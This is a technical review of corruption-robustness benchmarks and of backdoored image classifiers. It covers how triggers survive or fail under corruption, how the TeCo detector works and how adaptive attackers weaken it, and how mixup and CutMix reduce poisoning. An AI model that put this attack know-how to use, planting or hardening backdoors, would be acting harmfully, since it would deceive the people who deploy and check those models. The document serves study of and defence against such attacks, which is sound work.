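A second measure, relative robustness, compares a model f' that received some robustness treatment with the untreated model f:

τ(f') = acc₂(f') − acc₂(f)

Both measures are necessary. With an invented baseline, suppose an untreated model scores 76% on ordinary images and 63.5% on shifted ones, exactly on the line. The treated version scores 70% and 60%. The line predicts 56.2% on shifted images for a model with 70% ordinary accuracy, so the treatment has an effective robustness of +3.8 points. Its relative robustness is −3.5 points, because the treated model scores lower than the untreated one on shifted images. Someone choosing between the two would pick the untreated model, which is more accurate on both kinds of images.

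The line fits natural changes very well. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as ImageNet's test set, ordinary accuracy explained practically all the variation among standard models (r² = 1.00). On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95. Most robustness methods left models on the line. The main exceptions were models trained on more, and more varied, data, and even they were only slightly above it. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, a smaller change than the large drop in mCE that Orhan found for that family would suggest. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below the line, so quantity alone did not guarantee a gain.

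Performance on synthetic changes, including 38 corruptions, at best weakly predicted performance on natural ones. A method that lowers the mCE may therefore do little to improve accuracy on photographs taken in a new place or by a different group of people.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly strong correlations in satellite images, wildlife photographs, variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a task of estimating the position of objects. Changing the architecture, the training settings, the amount of data or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. The correlation was weaker for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for images of tissue samples. Miller and colleagues offer a possible explanation using a simple mathematical model, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the data's covariance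 (how its features vary together).

Clean accuracy explains nearly all of the variation in robustness on some tests, but models with similar clean accuracy can differ more on synthetic corruptions. This is consistent with results on ImageNet-C, where AugMix lowered mean corruption error (mCE) by much more than any change in clean accuracy could explain.

### LAION-C: corruptions that are rare on the web

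ImageNet-C is meant for models that have not seen its corruptions in training, a reasonable assumption when most models learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many now learn from collections like LAION, billions of captioned images gathered from the web, where blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found matching examples. A high score from a model trained on such data may come from familiarity with the corruptions, much as it did for AugMix on motion blur.

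Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, each at five levels of intensity. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the best person and the best of the 18 models in the published results, averaged over all levels.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
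| Glitched | shifts 4 to 20 regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the picture with short, bent vertical strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | alters the brightness of cells in a 14×14 grid | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% |

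Li and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking that LAION-C's images are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. One was their search. Another was that models did much worse on LAION-C, but this is the weakest reason because they had chosen the distortions and tuned the levels to be hard. The third was the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections by the features that a network extracts from them. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

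To allow comparison with people, the benchmark merges 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, chair and fruit. With 273 images per class, it has about 131,000 distorted images. Nineteen students sat in a darkened booth, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Together they completed 11,400 trials, and they received a small bonus for doing well.

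The best model, a very large network from the EVA family, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. People averaged 47.0%. Averaging the best person's score on each distortion gives 55.2%, which combines different people because each participant saw only two of the distortions. Four models scored above 55.2%. GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), general-purpose models from 2024 that answer questions about images, came close. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

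Li and colleagues describe this as a reversal, with models now outperforming people. The change is uneven, because the table shows that people matched or slightly beat the best models where a distortion broke up the whole picture. The models' large advantage was on covered or unevenly lit images. Stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models answer partly from the remaining background. The models' mistakes also overlapped only partly with people's. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical errors, agreement never rose much above 0.4.

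Models scored low even though the distorted images still contained the necessary information. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large model on about 336,000 images with the same six distortions, its average score rose from 57% to 88%. Training on the test corruptions works as well on LAION-C as it did on ImageNet-C, so LAION-C will remain useful only as long as developers keep its distortions out of their training data.

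LAION-C also ranks models differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means that about one pair of models in six is in the opposite order on the two benchmarks.

Clean accuracy still strongly predicts accuracy on LAION-C. Across the 16 image classifiers in the published results, ImageNet accuracy and LAION-C accuracy have a correlation of about 0.95, and each extra point on ImageNet goes with nearly four on LAION-C. But models with the same clean accuracy can have very different LAION-C scores. Two versions of the same mid-sized network scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet, but 36.4% and 47.1% on LAION-C. They differed in training data and in how finely they divide up the image, among other things, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

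### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. Researchers usually test these models with multiple-choice questions about pictures, and they can corrupt those pictures in the same way as ImageNet images.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built Bench-C, a benchmark of questions that models tend to answer differently when the image is corrupted. They started with 4,000 questions from six existing tests and kept 849 based on how three small models responded to corruption. Applying 19 corruptions at five severities gives 80,655 corrupted versions. This selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it also raises failure rates above what they would be on ordinary questions.

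All 13 models lost accuracy on average, by 4.0 to 11.5 percentage points. Corruption turned 23% of the originally correct answers wrong, but it also turned 10% of the originally wrong answers right. Sui and colleagues report that under mild corruption the second effect can outweigh the first, raising accuracy. They regard this mostly as instability rather than better perception.

Even an answer that stays the same can become less secure. Sui and colleagues therefore looked at the probability that a model gives to each option. Let C be the gap between a model's confidence in its answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Let S be the entropy of the options, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly. With Δ for the change from the clean to the corrupted image, and [z]₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, their robustness alignment score is

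RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

The second term penalises a model that becomes both worse aligned and more certain, and the third reduces the credit for an improvement if the model also becomes less certain. Suppose a model assigns the right option a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the corrupted one, with the rest spread evenly over the other options. Accuracy does not change. C rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and entropy also rises, so both penalties are zero and the score is −0.3.

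By this measure Qwen2.5-VL ranked last of the 13 models, although it had the highest accuracy on both clean images (66.7%) and corrupted ones (55.2%). Someone who needs correct answers would still choose it, but someone who relies on the model's confidence might not. Across all 13 models, the correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy is about 0.99, so the linear relationship from the ImageNet studies also holds for a newer kind of model, even on questions that Sui and colleagues selected for their sensitivity to corruption.

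Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested in *VLM-RobustBench* whether the severity of a corruption predicts how much harm it does. They used 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven on-or-off changes, for 133 conditions in all. Their main results cover nine models on samples from two question sets. On MMBench, which depends heavily on the pictures, a strong reduction in brightness lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 8.1 for a mild frosted-glass blur and 10.3 for turning the picture upside down. The worst condition was strong upsampling, a form of resizing, which lowered scores by 26 to 34 points.

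Glass blur lowered the InternVL3.5 family's scores by 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high. Saxena and colleagues suspect that small spatial rearrangements interfere with the way these models cut an image into patches. That would explain why strong JPEG compression, which leaves shapes in place, lowered the family's scores by less than one point. They did not test this explanation directly. The mCE already allows for differences between types of corruption, but an average over severities assumes that higher levels are harder, and for glass blur on these models they were easier.

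They also asked the questions without the images. This reduced accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. A model can look robust on MMMU-Pro because it hardly uses the image. On average, corrupting the images slightly improved one small model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

Saxena and colleagues also computed an mCE, using the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the baseline instead of AlexNet. On MMBench, the models rank in almost the same order by mCE as by clean accuracy. The one clear exception is InternVL3.5-8B, which ranked third on clean images and sixth by mCE.

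Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, applied blur, low contrast, rotation and central cropping to the pictures in chemistry and mathematics questions, and also cropped them progressively from each of the four sides. On one set of chemistry questions, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B appeared equally robust to the first group of changes, averaging 84.0% and 84.2%. Under progressive cropping from the sides, they averaged 42.8% and 71.3%.

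These results need caution, though the gap between those two models is probably too large to be chance. Most of the clean scores on that question set are exact multiples of 1/94, and those on a harder chemistry set are multiples of 1/46, so one question seems to be worth about one percentage point on the first set and two on the second. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the harder set with clean images, which is worse than guessing, and 13.6% with parts of the images missing. Rehman and Shafique reject an error in their code as the explanation, partly because repeated runs gave the same result, but runs that used the same prompt and the same program for reading the answers would repeat such an error. Their summary index is also hard to interpret, because it averages the loss of accuracy with changes in confidence, in the variety of answers and in the kinds of failure. LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.203 on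 the mathematics questions, where zero would mean no deterioration, although the model's accuracy was 32.41% with and without corruption.

### Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

Much of the experimental work on backdoors concerns adversarial training, so it matters whether adversarial robustness is a good proxy for corruption robustness. The two are related in theory, because both depend on which images a model gets wrong, but the relationship is weak in practice.

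*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* reports both for the same ImageNet models. Its method passes training images through an image-processing network and adjusts that network to make its output hard to classify. The first row below is an ordinary model, and the other rows are models trained with different image-processing networks. The last two columns give accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by one or two steps out of 255.

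| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | ImageNet-R accuracy | Attack, 1 step | Attack, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9% | 82.4 | 18.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| U-Net | 70.6% | 83.5 | 21.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| VQ-VAE | 60.3% | 78.3 | 23.4% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| EDSR | 73.1% | 79.6 | 23.2% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| CAE | 56.7% | 86.4 | 18.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The two models with the lowest mCE also resisted the one-step attack best, so the two kinds of robustness are somewhat connected. But all five had almost no resistance to a change of two steps, which nobody would notice. Nor does mCE simply follow clean accuracy, since the VQ-VAE version lost more than 14 points on clean images and still had the lowest mCE of the five.

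Orhan's Instagram-trained networks showed the same gap on a larger scale. By contrast, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made predictions much steadier but only slightly more accurate on corrupted images.

The testbed of 204 models adds a more natural example. Two of its test sets consist of video frames that look alike to a person, and each model is judged on its worst frame from a short stretch. Adversarially trained models did better on these sets than their ordinary accuracy predicted, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one and 4.9 on the other. But their relative robustness was negative. The adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network on the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. Adversarial training had made the networks steadier, but their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that they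 still got more of the difficult frames wrong.

Adversarial training changes clean accuracy, steadiness and corruption error by different amounts, and any of these changes might cause its effect on a backdoor. An experiment showing that adversarial training helps or hurts against a backdoor therefore doesn't show what effect AugMix or a lower mCE would have.

### What a ranking can support

A benchmark score is evidence for how models rank on the corruptions and severities tested, provided all models are scored the same way on the same images. It is weaker evidence for how they rank under other conditions. One pair of models in six changes order between ImageNet-C and LAION-C, and two models that tie on blur and rotation can differ by almost 30 points on images cropped from the side.

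A comparison meant to show whether a training method made a model robust also has to allow for clean accuracy, either by using models with similar clean scores or by measuring distance from the line. It also helps to know what the model trained on. A large gain on corruptions that resemble the training images is real, and useful to anyone whose camera produces those corruptions, but it is poor evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar ones.

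The strong influence of clean accuracy makes backdoors harder to detect with these benchmarks, because a successful attack leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. If clean accuracy largely determines accuracy under corruption, a trojaned model should usually score close to an unpoisoned model of the same design on every benchmark described here. This is an inference, since none of the benchmarks includes a trojaned model.

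## Testing trojaned models under corruption

Researchers have tested backdoored models with the same kinds of image corruption that the benchmarks use. Some triggers fail under mild corruption, while others still work when corruption is severe enough to make the model misclassify many more trigger-free images. The detection method TeCo checks individual images for a related unevenness in how corruption affects the model's predictions.

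### Which corruptions disable a trigger

In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) planted a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to test images containing the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate for the three corruptions they considered most common.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
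|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 91.2% | 88.7% | 85.6% | 81.0% | 74.6% |
| Contrast | 70.0% | 55.2% | 16.8% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| JPEG compression | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.2% | 44.3% | 39.2% |

At the highest severity, the trigger still worked on three in four images after a brightness change but on only 6.9% after a contrast change, no more than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. One plausible reason is that lowering the contrast pulls every pixel, including the trigger's, towards grey, while brightening mostly preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels.

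These figures don't show whether the model recovered the correct label. A severe loss of contrast also hides the object, so an image that no longer gets the attacker's label may get another wrong label. A corruption is useful as a defence only if it disables the trigger and leaves the object recognisable. The results also come from a single model with a digital trigger.

Physical triggers can be much more robust. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects such as sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and clip-on earrings. They trained face-recognition networks on these photographs, a quarter of which showed the trigger and had the attacker's label. In one network, six of the seven objects had an attack success rate of at least 98%. The earrings reached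 only 69%, and further tests showed that objects worked poorly as triggers when they were off the face.

Wenger and colleagues then blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added Gaussian noise, without changing the training data. Several of these treatments noticeably reduced accuracy on photographs without the trigger, but the attack success rate remained high, especially for the sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects. For some of the smaller triggers, accuracy and attack success declined together. In a separate test, they filmed volunteers with a phone in a new setting, and the bandana triggered the backdoor in about 95% of the still images.

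Training may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A digital patch usually looks the same in every poisoned image, so a network can learn to respond only to that exact pattern. The bandana appeared in varied surroundings, and Wenger and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training photographs, so their network had to learn to recognise the trigger despite these changes. That would also help it recognise a blurred bandana. Neither study tested this explanation, and the size of the objects probably matters too.

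A tolerant trigger has a drawback for the attacker because other objects can also set off the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues photographed people wearing 26 common accessories, and more than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. A model's owner who notices such mistakes may start looking for a backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much ten kinds of trigger could change before they stopped working. Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct triggers from a finished model, separated trojaned models from clean ones better the more change the trigger tolerated (r² = 0.60).

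Attackers can also design triggers to survive compression, so compressing every incoming image is not a dependable defence.

### Predictions that noise barely changes

*Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that a backdoored model's classification of a triggered image is robust to noise, even though a picture of a dog with a small patch in the corner is still mostly a picture of a dog.

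They made 250 copies of each test image, added different random Gaussian noise to each copy, and counted the labels that the model gave them. If p_k is the share of copies assigned to class k, their measure of instability is the entropy of these shares:

W(x) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

W is zero when all 250 copies get the same label. With natural logarithms, it is 0.50 when 200 copies get one label and 50 get another. The procedure is adapted from randomized smoothing, a technique for proving that small changes cannot alter a prediction.

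Grosse and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. With moderate noise, W was close to zero on images with a working trigger and clearly higher on clean images. A similar pattern that was absent from the training data had no such effect. Networks that had learned their trigger better made steadier predictions, with a correlation between attack success and average W of −0.77 on CIFAR-10 and −0.58 on Fashion-MNIST.

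They suggest that a working trigger makes the rest of the image nearly irrelevant, so noise there has little effect. These models would therefore score better on triggered images than on clean ones under a metric that rewards steady predictions, such as ImageNet-P's.

The contrast may be exaggerated on CIFAR-10, where Grosse and colleagues stopped training early, at about 60% clean accuracy, because they worried that overfitting might affect the results. A partly trained network's predictions on clean images probably change more easily than those of a fully trained one.

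Stable predictions also don't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to compute patterns that pushed images into a chosen class, including on networks trained only on clean data. Predictions around images with these patterns were just as stable, although the networks had never seen the patterns in training. Stability therefore shows that a pattern dominates the prediction, which can happen without poisoning.

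### TeCo: detecting a trigger from uneven damage

If a trigger survives noise but fails under low contrast, the model's prediction for an image carrying it will be more stable under the first corruption than the second. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* uses this inconsistency in TeCo, a test for individual images that needs only the model's predicted labels. Earlier researchers had noticed that some image changes disable a trigger and others do not, but mostly relied on one change at a time. DeepSweep, another defence, combines several changes but also retrains the model.

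TeCo first records the model's label for the original image. It then applies each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 1, 2 and so on up to 5, and stops when the label changes. For corruption c, let

L_c = the lowest severity at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does

The image's score is the standard deviation of the 15 values. TeCo flags the image if the score is above a threshold γ.

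The following severity lists are invented. Each list follows the order in which the corruptions appeared earlier, from Gaussian noise to JPEG compression.

| Image | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
| Triggered | 6, 6, 6 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 6, 5, 3, 6 | 2, 6, 2, 5 | 4 | 1.93 |

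For the clean image, the squared distances from the mean add up to 8, so the standard deviation is the square root of 8/15, or 0.73. For the triggered image, they add up to 56, which gives a standard deviation of 1.93. With a threshold of 1, TeCo flags only the triggered image.

TeCo does not use the mean in its decision. A trigger that survived all 15 corruptions at every severity would produce fifteen 6s and a score of zero, so TeCo would classify the triggered image as clean. The bandana might come close to that score, since it survived blur, compression and noise, but the TeCo paper tested only digital triggers.

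### How well TeCo works

The developers tested seven attacks on five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, a set of German traffic signs and a 200-class part of ImageNet. They used four network architectures, two on the small images and two on the ImageNet photographs, and poisoned 10% of the training data in every case. One attack required too much computation on the ImageNet photographs, which left 68 combinations of attack, dataset and architecture.

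The TeCo paper compares TeCo with two other detectors. STRIP blends an incoming image with various clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same. FreqDetector doesn't use the model. It is trained on clean images and artificially altered copies, then looks for traces of a trigger in the image's frequency pattern. Both need clean images, and STRIP also needs the model's probabilities.

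The results below are AUROC values, averaged over datasets and architectures. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered image a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Attack | Trigger | TeCo | FreqDetector | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a patch | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Blended | a faint pattern over the whole image | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
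| Low-frequency | a smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Input-aware | a different pattern for each image | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| WaNet | a slight warp | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LIRA | a nearly invisible change, different for each image | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| SSBA | a nearly invisible change, different for each image | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

TeCo averaged 0.943 over the ten pairings of dataset and architecture, compared with 0.85 for FreqDetector and 0.69 for STRIP. Its main advantage is consistency. FreqDetector outperformed TeCo on two of the seven attacks and STRIP did slightly better than TeCo on one, but both were close to chance on WaNet.

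TeCo also had weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer, it scored only 0.682 against BadNets, while FreqDetector scored 0.989. It also did worse when each class had its own wrong target, so that the trigger made the model label class 1 as class 4, class 2 as class 5 and so on. When the developers tested this on traffic signs, TeCo's average fell to 0.775, just below FreqDetector's 0.791, though FreqDetector's results varied much more from attack to attack.

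AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a user has to choose one. With the threshold γ fixed at 1, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly on test sets with roughly equal numbers of clean and triggered images. Setting the threshold from 50 clean images raised this to about 90%, but TeCo is meant to work without clean data.

Even a well-chosen threshold would produce many false alarms. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, the best thresholds flagged an average of 12% of clean images and missed 4% of triggered ones. If one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, then among 10,000 images TeCo would catch nine or ten of the ten triggered ones and also flag about 1,200 clean ones. TeCo can need up to 75 extra classifications per image, although it still worked well when its developers left out the higher severities.

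### Why triggered images react unevenly

TeCo's developers suspect that the cause is training on two objectives at once. With the notation used earlier, where T adds the trigger and k is the target class, the attacker's training minimises

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(T(x)), k)

The first sum rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second rewards the target label on triggered ones. The model can most easily satisfy the second by learning a shortcut from the trigger to the label. A trigger is usually simpler than an object, so a given corruption may destroy the few features the shortcut depends on or leave them all intact. An object has many more features, and different corruptions degrade them at more similar rates. The developers support this with measurements taken during training. As the model got better at the two objectives, its responses to corrupted clean images and corrupted triggered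 images moved further apart. They left a formal explanation to later work.

TeCo's results for different groups of corruptions fit what Grosse and colleagues found about noise. Its average AUROC was 0.945 with all 15 corruptions. Removing the three noise corruptions reduced it to 0.771, but removing any other family left it at 0.923 or higher. Noise corruptions alone gave 0.780, while noise plus any one other family gave at least 0.90. TeCo's developers conclude that variety matters. Most of the signal also seems to come from comparing how noise and other corruptions change the model's predictions, as expected if noise barely affects predictions on triggered images.

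Triggers withstand some kinds of interference better than others, so it is risky to generalise from one test to another. Wenger and colleagues found that STRIP caught only 11% to 41% of images containing their physical triggers, depending on the object. They attribute this to STRIP's blending of images, which made the objects less visible. STRIP caught 41% of the images with sunglasses and 39% of those with the bandana, although both triggers had survived noise and blur very well.

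An attacker who knows about TeCo can also try to evade it. TeCo's developers tested this by training models to react to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. This made TeCo less accurate, but it also lowered clean accuracy and usually attack success, sometimes severely. For one attack on CIFAR-10, these losses were small and TeCo did little better than guessing, although the same approach did not defeat it on two other datasets. Uneven damage from corruption is common among existing attacks, but a backdoor can work without much of it.

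### What ImageNet-C would record

ImageNet-C contains no triggered images, so testing on it would miss the uneven reactions that TeCo detects. In TeCo's experiments on clean images, most of a trojaned model's accuracy curves fell together as severity rose, so an ordinary corruption score may not reveal the backdoor.

Confirming this would require comparing trojaned and uninfected models on the same corrupted images. The main experiments in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* include only trojaned models, but the supplement describes one check on an uninfected traffic-sign model. With thresholds taken from trojaned models, TeCo flagged about 55% of the uninfected model's clean images, compared with typically 12% or less for trojaned models. By this measure, the uninfected model reacted to corruption less evenly than the trojaned ones.

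The developers suggest using this difference to find trojaned models, by running TeCo on a batch of clean images and treating a low rate of alarms as suspicious. If the difference appeared in other models too, a model's predictions on corrupted clean images would show a trace of the backdoor after all. But the check covers only one dataset and one architecture, and a threshold taken from another model may simply fit badly.

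Mean corruption error would probably not reveal such a trace anyway, because it averages over images. For example, two models could be tested on the same two images under noise and blur. Model A gets both images wrong from severity 3 upwards under both corruptions. Model B gets the first image wrong from severity 1 under noise but only at severity 5 under blur, and the second only at severity 5 under noise but from severity 1 under blur. Each model makes six errors under noise and six under blur, so their corruption errors are identical. TeCo's score would be 0 for both images in model A and 2 for both in model B. A benchmark would have to report results image by image to show the difference.

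All these experiments test models that already have a backdoor, and the researchers favoured backdoors that worked. TeCo's developers chose a 10% poisoning rate to make the attacks strong, and Grosse and colleagues excluded triggers that did worse than chance from their correlations. These choices leave out cases where a model resisted learning a trigger.

One of TeCo's additional tests comes closer to answering that question. It used three backdoor attacks on traffic-sign models trained with corruptions as data augmentation. TeCo's average AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.93 without the augmentation, so it could still distinguish triggered images from clean ones. But the paper does not report the attack success rates of these models, and a trigger could remain detectable even if it worked less often.

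## Experiments with data augmentation on poisoned data

Data augmentation is the main way to improve corruption scores. AugMix, for example, improved them on ImageNet-C. The closest available test of whether such gains extend to backdoor resistance is to apply augmentation to a poisoned training set and check whether the model still learns the backdoor. Most published experiments use CIFAR-10 and augmentations that were not designed for corruption benchmarks.

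### How researchers usually test a defence

Experimenters usually test a defence that acts during training by poisoning a standard dataset with a known attack, then training one model normally and another with the defence. A good defence greatly lowers the attack success rate and only slightly reduces accuracy on clean data. Other defences are meant to find or remove a backdoor in a model that has already been trained.

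A November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues covers 183 papers, most of them from nine leading conferences on security and AI. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, and 33% act during training. Less than 5% either clean or augment the data before training or combine several stages.

The review found large gaps in the testing. Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and tries to get around it. Clean-label attacks were rare, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success rates, but fewer than half in either group reported clean accuracy. A defence can bring attack success to zero by ruining the model, so attack success rates mean little without clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues name no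 metric that measures accuracy on corrupted images.

Abad and colleagues also tested about 15 defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence kept attack success near zero and clean accuracy usable. The others left the backdoor working, reduced accuracy to almost nothing or failed to finish. They used each defence's default settings, which they admit may have disadvantaged some. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half, so a single run is weak evidence that a defence works.

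Wu, Chen and colleagues made an earlier attempt to standardise such tests with *BackdoorBench*, published in 2022. They ran eight attacks against nine defences and against no defence, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, with five networks and four datasets, for a total of 8,000 combinations. They also reported robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, which shows whether a defence restores the right label or replaces the attacker's label with another wrong one. Defences that stopped the attack mostly restored the right label on CIFAR-10, but often did not on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have many more classes.

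Wu and colleagues trained all their models without augmentation, so that differences in the results would come from the attacks and defences alone. This was reasonable, but the largest set of backdoor results of its time therefore contains no evidence about augmentation. Training without augmentation also left some networks with poor accuracy. EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.9% for a variant of ResNet-18, and at least four of the eight attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, failed to plant a backdoor in it. Perhaps a network that learns its ordinary task badly also learns the trigger badly. If so, some of the fall in attack success under a strong augmentation could occur because the model learns less.

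### Mixup and CutMix

The augmentations that researchers have tested most directly against backdoors are mixup and CutMix, both designed to improve ordinary accuracy. Mixup blends two whole images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, the method combines a picture of a truck and one of a deer into an image that is 70% truck and 30% deer, and the network learns to label it in the same proportions. The method can also combine more than two images.

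CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area:

x̂ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

M is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 everywhere else. The rectangle's sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so with λ = 0.75 on a 32×32 image, it measures 16×16 pixels and covers a quarter of the area.

A network learns a backdoor because the trigger reliably accompanies the target label. Suppose the target class is "truck" and the attacker has put a small patch on the trucks in the training set. CutMix can disrupt this association in several ways. A piece of a deer may cover the patch while leaving most of the truck visible, so the network has to learn what trucks look like. A piece of a truck may carry the whole patch onto a deer, pairing the patch with a label that is mostly "deer". The edge of the pasted rectangle may also cut through the patch.

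Mixup fades the patch to a fraction λ of its strength and reduces the "truck" part of the label to the same fraction. If every truck has a patch, the patch's strength still gives the exact proportion of "truck" in the label.

### CutMix and mixup against a patch

The first test, by Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, supports this. They added 4×4-pixel patches to CIFAR-10 images of one target class, left the labels correct, and trained a ResNet-18. They patched either every training image in that class (10% of the training set) or a tenth of them (1%). Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *DP-InstaHide* with 20 runs instead of four.

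Both papers measure "poison success", which is the attack success rate on images from a single other class.

| Target-class images with a patch | Training | Poison success, 2020 | Poison success, 2021 | Clean accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ordinary | 100% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| All | mixup | 100% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| All | CutMix | 36% | 14.1% | 94.2% |
| One in ten | ordinary | 57% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
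| One in ten | mixup | 42% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| One in ten | CutMix | 23% | 7.0% | 95.1% |

When every target-class image was patched, CutMix reduced poison success from 98.3% to 14.1%, while with mixup it was 99.8%. CutMix also raised clean accuracy by about nine points. The ordinary model was trained on no unpatched images of the target class and seems to have learned little about the class except the patch. Its clean accuracy was about 85%, which is what remains of 94.3% after losing one class in ten. CutMix produced mixed images without the patch, and the network learned the class from those.

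A developer would probably notice an attack that makes the model fail on an entire class of clean images. Patching only one image in ten is more realistic, but that attack was weak from the start, as Turner and colleagues' work on clean-label poisoning suggests it would be. Mixup about halved poison success in the 2021 runs, presumably because the network now had plenty of unpatched trucks to learn from and needed the patch less. CutMix reduced poison success to 7.0%. Two older defences, which try to filter poisoned images out of the training set, left it at 44.0% and 48.3%.

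The exact size of the benefit is uncertain. With CutMix, the poison success rate was 36% in the four runs of the 2020 version and 14.1% in the 20 runs of the 2021 version. But the ranking was the same in both versions, and CutMix did not reduce clean accuracy in either.

Borgnia and colleagues also tested two stronger attacks in 2021. Against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, poison success was 65% with ordinary training, 25% with mixup and 15% with CutMix. Against a hidden-trigger attack, which alters the training images so that a patch will work later, the figures were 60%, 20% and 10%. All of these are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with counting each of the 20 trials as a single success or failure. If so, CutMix beat mixup by only two trials against each attack. Both methods clearly helped, but these results don't establish which was better.

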